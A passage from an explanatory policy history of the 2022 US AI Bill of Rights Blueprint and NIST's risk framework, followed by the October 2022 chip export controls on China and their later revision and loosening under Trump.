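- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a trained person who can correct mistakes quickly.

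Under the fourth principle, developers should use only "fully transparent models" in high-stakes settings, meaning models whose behavior they can explain in advance. Read literally, this would rule out large neural networks such as GPT-3, because nobody could explain their behavior that completely.

### One hospital algorithm, five principles

OSTP illustrated discrimination with the case of an algorithm that health systems had used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future needs from the cost of their past care. Black patients had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of equally sick white patients, and the algorithm gave them lower scores. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented this in Science in 2019. They calculated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients the algorithm selected automatically from 17.7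 to 46.5 percent.

Under the first principle, the developer would have to justify what the model predicts, and cost is a poor measure of illness. This step matters because the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem. A discrimination test would reveal the gap in scores between Black and white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The developer could then train the model to predict active chronic conditions, one of the remedies the researchers had proposed. If nothing worked, the hospital should reconsider using the algorithm at all.

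Privacy rules would let the hospital use patients' records for their care but not sell the scores. OSTP gave the example of breathing machines for sleep apnea that sent usage data to insurers, which could then refuse to pay for the device. Under the notice principle, the hospital would tell a patient who missed out on extra care that a score had played a part, and which facts had lowered it. Finally, the patient could ask a clinician to reconsider, and the hospital would have to act on the clinician's decision. In one case OSTP described, hospital software confused a woman's medication history with her dog's. Her doctors were afraid to override it, and she went without pain relief.

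### Legal force and exceptions

OSTP stated on the Blueprint's second page that the document "is non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", and it created no right to sue. *White House Issues Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), from the employers' group HR Policy Association, calls the word "blueprint" a "step back" from the original plan.

The exceptions were also broad. Police could withhold notice to protect their sources and methods. Defense and intelligence agencies could rely on their own AI principles, and any agency might find that some of the Blueprint's principles did not suit its mission. A firmer order, issued by President Trump in December 2020, already required most federal agencies to follow nine principles for AI outside national security and defense.

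The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* lists related work by more than a dozen agencies, which the administration announced on the same day. Some of it was months old, such as guidance from May 2022 on hiring software and disability. Some was only planned, such as rules on commercial surveillance, which the Federal Trade Commission was "exploring" and had not issued by the time Biden left office.

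The Department of Health and Human Services got further. It had proposed banning discrimination by clinical algorithms, and its final 2024 rule required health providers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce it. Under that rule, a hospital using the algorithm in OSTP's example would have had to look for such discrimination. The department's authority came from the Affordable Care Act, not the Blueprint.

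### Too weak or too broad

Civil rights groups liked the principles and wanted them enforced. Alan Butler, who ran the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), said the White House "must build the framework" to put them into practice, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited "AI Bill of Rights" Document* (2022). ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union told reporters she wanted enforcement above all in policing and national security, according to The Record's *White House releases AI 'bill of rights' blueprint, calling for privacy protections*. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House's blueprint* also calls the treatment of law enforcement perhaps the greatest limitation, and expresses doubt that companies that profit from opaque systems would regulate themselves.

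Nelson answered that the practices "aren't just aspirational; they are achievable", and her team called the agency actions "only a down payment". The reply was fair on the Blueprint's content but not on enforcement, which was beyond OSTP's power. The Blueprint acknowledged that some of its protections would need new laws. A national privacy bill that would have enacted one of them cleared a House committee 53 to 2 in July 2022 but never reached a vote of the full House.

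The US Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, feared that the Blueprint would hold American companies back against foreign rivals, according to WRAL TechWire. It preferred voluntary frameworks like the one NIST was writing. The Blueprint's scope was wide. OSTP's examples of systems it covered ranged from credit scores and ankle monitors to traffic control, and some of the systems did not need AI.

OSTP had anticipated this complaint in the text, arguing that simple tools can do the same damage as sophisticated ones, that safeguards should be proportionate to the possible harm, and that strong safety rules had not stopped carmakers from innovating. The hospital case supports the first point, since the fault lay in the choice of what to predict and had little to do with how advanced the software was.

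### Why present harms came first

The Blueprint does not discuss AI more capable than people, or the possibility of people losing control of it. OSTP extended the scope to systems that "may not yet exist", but only if they could affect rights, opportunities or access to services. The Blueprint's warning about AI-generated images concerns apps that make fake nude pictures of real people.

This choice of subject was deliberate. Venkatasubramanian, who later dismissed the focus on AI catastrophe as speculation, wanted policy to begin with harms people were already suffering, and the Blueprint argues for this mostly through examples. Algorithms had cut off disabled people's home care, led police to arrest the wrong men, and flagged honest claimants for fraud. Investigators could identify the victims and trace the faults, so officials could check whether a remedy worked. Many remedies already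 existed, and delay would hurt people who often had little means of fighting back.

The argument is convincing for starting with documented harms but less so for leaving out advanced AI, because anyone who waits for documented harm will miss a danger that has not yet occurred. The Blueprint's first principle includes testing before release, access for outside evaluators and a willingness to cancel a launch, all of which would also be useful for a much more powerful system.

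### NIST's framework

NIST published drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework in March and August 2022 and the final version in January 2023. It is also voluntary, but its starting point is the organization that builds or uses a system. The organization performs four functions:

1. **Govern:** decide who is responsible for AI risks, and under what policies.
2. **Map:** work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm.
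3. **Measure:** test the system and track the risks.
4. **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

The Blueprint says the hospital's patients should not face a biased score, while NIST's framework has the hospital look for the bias and then decide how much risk to tolerate. This flexibility helps explain why the Chamber preferred NIST's approach. NIST also went further than OSTP on extreme dangers, with one sentence saying that developers should safely stop work on a system when "catastrophic risks are present" until they can manage the risks.

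In October 2023 NAIAC recommended a "rights-respecting approach" to using the NIST framework, which brought the two documents closer together.

### Into an executive order and out again

Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 turned parts of the Blueprint into instructions. In CSIS's *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance* (2024), Ben Buchanan, by then the White House special adviser on AI, credited Nelson's team with the original vision and described the order as narrower but "more concrete." The order also covered dangers that the Blueprint had not, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

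The Blueprint's closest successor was a memo that the Office of Management and Budget issued under that order in March 2024, which made much of the Blueprint compulsory for federal agencies. Agencies using AI in decisions that affected people's rights had to test it, monitor it for discrimination, notify people it harmed, and offer human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out.

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Fortune (2025) predicted that staff cuts would end the AI Safety Institute, which Biden had created at NIST, but it survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2025 the budget office replaced the 2024 memo. Agencies must still test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply. The new memo dropped the separate duties to look for discrimination and offer an opt-out.

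The Blueprint is now on an archived copy of the Biden White House website. NIST's framework is still in use, although the Trump administration told NIST in its July 2025 AI plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a legal defense if they follow NIST's guidance.

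## The chip export controls of October 7, 2022

Three days after OSTP published the Blueprint, BIS issued binding rules. They required a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines for making advanced chips, and BIS would normally refuse it. The officials who came from CSET and the NSCAI had prepared the plan over the previous two years.

### Why compute

Ben Buchanan made the basic argument in the summer of 2020, while he was still at Georgetown, in the Foreign Affairs article "The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong". He argued that AI depends on data, algorithms and compute, but that policymakers concentrated on the first two, where China was doing well. They treated compute as "a boring commodity", he wrote, although it gave governments "a powerful point of leverage".

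People can copy data and publish algorithms, but a chip is a physical object that very few companies can make. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, written for CSET, Saif Khan (2021) explained that only TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States ran state-of-the-art factories. They relied on design software that came almost entirely from American firms, and on machines from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. China's best production was about six years behind.

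In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan said the scaling-laws paper and GPT-3 had convinced him and others about to join the Biden administration that more compute would keep producing better AI. They could not yet prove this, but they were willing to base policy on it.

### Two proposals and the rule

Khan published his brief in January 2021. Two months later, NSCAI made similar proposals in *Technology Protection*, chapter 14 of its report, and in the attached action plan. The proposals differ in important ways from the rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

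| | Khan, January 2021 | NSCAI, March 2021 | BIS, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep China dependent on imported advanced chips | Stay two generations ahead | Limit China's ability to buy advanced chips or make them |
| Chipmaking equipment | Refuse licenses for key tools | Refuse licenses for high-end tools, especially lithography | Refuse licenses for listed tools and for advanced Chinese-owned factories |
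| AI chips | Sell for peaceful commercial uses, refuse the military and human rights abusers | Sell, but require sellers to certify the use and report sales every quarter | Refuse licenses for nearly all buyers in China |
| Allies | Act together, and avoid acting alone where other suppliers exist | Align policy with the Netherlands and Japan | Act first and keep negotiating |

Khan had an economic reason for treating machines and chips differently. If China could not build advanced factories, other countries would build them and buy the same machines, so toolmakers would lose little in the long run. Chip designers could not replace their Chinese customers in this way. Chinese companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the roughly $15 billion a year Beijing spent subsidizing its own industry. Khan warned that broad chip controls could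 "severely and irreparably harm" the American industry. The NSCAI commissioners also warned against "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors".

Khan compared several possible limits on exports of chipmaking equipment. Chipmakers label each generation of their technology in nanometers, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. With a limit at 16 nanometers, China's chips would cost five times as much as the best ones for the same work, and the limit would affect about $1.1 billion of China's equipment purchases in 2021. A limit at 28 nanometers would raise the cost to 13 times as much, but would affect $7.5 billion of purchases. BIS chose a limit close to 16 nanometers.

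### From the transition to October 2022

The order to start work on the controls came during Biden's presidential transition, according to The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials. Tarun Chhabra led the effort at the National Security Council and brought in the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, supported him. The original order covered chipmaking equipment, and the team later added AI chips. Biden told the team to keep the controls narrow, but to "go for the jugular" in competition with China more broadly.

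Biden approved the controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were slow. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was preparing to produce its new H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August, China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. A former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a response to this, but it made them more urgent. That month, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China.

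Sullivan explained the change of policy on September 16 at a meeting held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, the NSCAI's private successor. He said that staying "a couple of generations" ahead, which had been the commission's goal, was no longer enough, and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

BIS issued the rule three weeks later without waiting for the allies. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, said the United States was willing to go alone as "a down payment" and to show that it had "skin in the game". Acting alone was a gamble. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Both countries agreed to join at the end of January 2023, though their controls remained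 looser than the American ones.

### What the rule required

- **AI chips.** Sellers needed a license to export to China any chip that exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. BIS expected about 1,600 extra applications a year and would presume that the answer was no.
- **Supercomputers.** Sellers needed a license for many chips and computer parts if they knew that a buyer would use them in a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defined this as a system capable of 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations per second, or 200 quadrillion at lower precision, in a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less. That is a cube about 35 feet on each side.
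- **Chip factories.** Sellers needed a license for any item under US export rules, however ordinary, if they knew it would help to make advanced chips in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the limits: processors with the newer three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, working memory at 18 nanometers or below, and storage chips with at least 128 layers. BIS would presume refusal for Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case.
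- **US persons.** American citizens, residents and companies needed a license to help make such chips in China, even if every product involved was foreign. Delivering a machine, arranging a delivery and repairing equipment all counted as help.
- **The foreign direct product rule.** BIS extended the chip and supercomputer controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

The foreign direct product rule closed an obvious loophole by extending the controls to chips made abroad with American machines and software. If a Chinese company designed an AI chip that exceeded the limits and paid TSMC to make it in Taiwan, TSMC would need a US license to send it to China, because TSMC would use American equipment and software to make it. The Trump administration had used this method against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020. BIS applied a broader version of the rule, which also covered many less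 powerful products, to 28 Chinese organizations, including the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek and several supercomputing centers.

The rule took effect in stages between October 7 and October 21. A temporary license allowed companies to keep testing and assembling controlled chips in China until April 2023 if the chips were for customers elsewhere.

### Why the A800 escaped

BIS measured a chip's computing speed by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The limit was 4,800. A chip also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more before the control applied. Nvidia's published figures show how this worked:

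| Chip | Operations (trillions per second) × bits | Link to other Nvidia chips (gigabytes per second) | Controlled in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 | No |

Both chips also have an ordinary connection that adds 64 gigabytes per second, but the A800's total is still well below the limit. Nvidia kept the A100's full computing speed and slowed only the link between chips. It made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

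The link matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers can organize the work so the chips exchange less data. BIS later concluded that the modified chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as Allen (2025) reported for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

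In October 2023 BIS removed the data-exchange test, so the A800's score of 4,992 was enough to subject it to the controls. The bureau also began to measure computing speed relative to a chip's size, to stop buyers from getting around the controls by combining many smaller chips. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that in hindsight he would have used this measure in 2022.

The delay was partly political. The Wire China reported that during the 2023 revision, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800. The White House and the other three departments refused.

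### The motives

BIS justified the rule by citing China's military modernization and its surveillance of its own citizens. The uses it named were the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, military planning, autonomous systems and the interception of communications. As evidence, it cited two supercomputers that China's National University of Defense Technology had built with American processors and that BIS believed were used for nuclear weapons work.

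The military explanation fits the supercomputer controls better than the near-total ban on AI chips, which also covered companies with ordinary commercial uses. BIS argued that China deliberately mixes its civilian and military industries, so a seller often cannot tell where a product will end up. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, told The Wire China that the military explanation was "a nice lie" and that the controls were really about economic competition.

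Another possible motive was an expectation of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Buchanan rejected this explanation in his interview with ChinaTalk, saying the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies" because the same chips already helped with nuclear weapons and codebreaking. That is a sound defense of the policy, but he and his colleagues cared about chips because they expected more compute to keep improving AI, a view they did not have to persuade the rest of the government to share.

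The safety risks of advanced AI played even less of a part in the official case for the rule. Khan had raised them in 2021, when he suggested monitoring sales of AI chips and restricting buyers whose conduct might start a "race to the bottom compromising safety in advanced systems". BIS did not cite these risks among its reasons for the rule.

### How much came from CSET

Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the NSCAI were the two most influential institutions outside government on this question. The evidence on equipment supports him. Khan had recommended refusing exports to Chinese factories by default, with exceptions for factories owned by American and allied companies, and BIS did both. Khan had also described the foreign direct product rule as a way to control AI chips. He argued that restricting American tools would put "skin in the game", a phrase Estevez also used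 in 2022, and encourage allies to follow.

These ideas also came from sources other than CSET. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*, written while Mark Esper was defense secretary (2019–2020), also proposes equipment controls because compute drives progress in AI. CNAS recommended stronger equipment controls with allies. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML, the world's leading maker of lithography machines, from selling its best machines to China.

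The rule contradicted Khan's brief, which had advised selling AI chips to ordinary businesses. The government he had joined decided not to. Acting first without allies departed less from his advice, at least for chips, because he had written that the United States could control AI chips alone if it had to. CSET's research therefore helps explain which tools the government used, but not why it stopped most sales. Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead explains that better.

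### What happened to the chips and the machines

The controls succeeded most clearly in keeping China behind in manufacturing. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that China still has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest circuit patterns, and that Huawei makes only a fraction of what the American-led industry produces. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in June 2025 that China could make about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than its companies wanted.

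The main gap was older lithography machines. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, used immersion lithography, the generation before extreme ultraviolet, to make the 7-nanometer processor in a phone that Huawei launched in August 2023. Khan and the NSCAI had both wanted to stop sales of these machines, but the United States does not make them. BIS could have tried to block foreign sales with the foreign direct product rule, as it did for chips, which Buchanan described to ChinaTalk as the more aggressive option. The administration chose to negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese instead.

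China kept buying other equipment in large quantities. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan, cited a chart showing that exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls began. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that state-owned companies supplied 69 percent of the major toolmakers' Chinese revenue in 2024, and that some buyers hid their identities to get American technology. Ball (2025) testified to the House that the equipment controls had "large gaps."

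### Objections and replies

Buchanan considered weak enforcement the best argument against the policy, since BIS had been short of money for years, but he said the government could enforce the rules if it hired enough people. The Wire China reported in 2025 that BIS had instead lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export policy and licenses. Researchers at CNAS estimated that year that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

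**American companies would lose sales.** Lam Research, a large toolmaker, told investors in October 2022 that it expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue the following year. CNAS (2023) argued that the controls were too blunt because they also stopped harmless commercial purchases, and that they could eventually weaken the market position they relied on. Nvidia has so far avoided the severe damage that Khan feared. China's share of its revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024, but its sales there almost tripled. This is weak evidence about the effect of a complete ban, because Nvidia could sell modified chips for most of that time.

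One objection to the controls was that they would make China self-reliant sooner. Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argued that they encouraged China to develop its own tools and buy from other countries. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* counters that China had wanted to replace foreign equipment long before the controls. Both can be right, because Beijing already had the policy, but Chinese chipmakers had little reason to risk using worse domestic machines while they could still buy the best American ones. The controls gave them that reason, but also left China with fewer advanced chips for several years.

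China also retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which later gave it something to bargain with.

### The controls under Trump

The Biden administration added rules until its last weeks. In December 2024 BIS restricted the fast memory that AI chips need and extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands.

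In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the separate "AI diffusion" rule, which would have limited sales of AI chips to most of the world. The Trump administration rescinded this rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. The October 2022 controls on China remained in force, although press accounts sometimes describe the rescission as the end of Biden's chip controls.

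Trump loosened those controls in two steps. The first was for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 limits. Its score of 148 × 16 = 2,368 was just below the limit of 2,400 for chips of its type. The administration blocked its sale in April 2025, then agreed in August to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Supporters of the deal called the chip obsolete. Liza Tobin, who had worked on China at the NSC under both Trump and Biden, told The Wire China that the United States had "handed China the key" to its biggest constraint in AI.

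The easing of January 2026 went much further. BIS replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 and had limited memory speed. Eligible chips include Nvidia's H200, which scores about 15,800, more than three times the original limit and over six times the H20's score. Sellers must submit the chips to independent testing in the United States and may send China at most half as many as they sell to American customers. Trump also imposed a 25 percent tariff on these chips, which gives the government a share of the sales when the chips pass through the United States. More powerful chips still face a presumption of refusal.

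The White House team that had designed the controls was gone by then. Trump dismissed the NSC's senior director for technology in April 2025 and later closed the directorate.

The equipment controls changed less, and the dispute over older machines continued in 2026. AI Policy Bulletin (2026) reported in April that ASML was still selling to Chinese companies and servicing their machines. BIS has issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies. Khan had raised that problem in 2021, when he proposed checks on large purchases of cloud computing.
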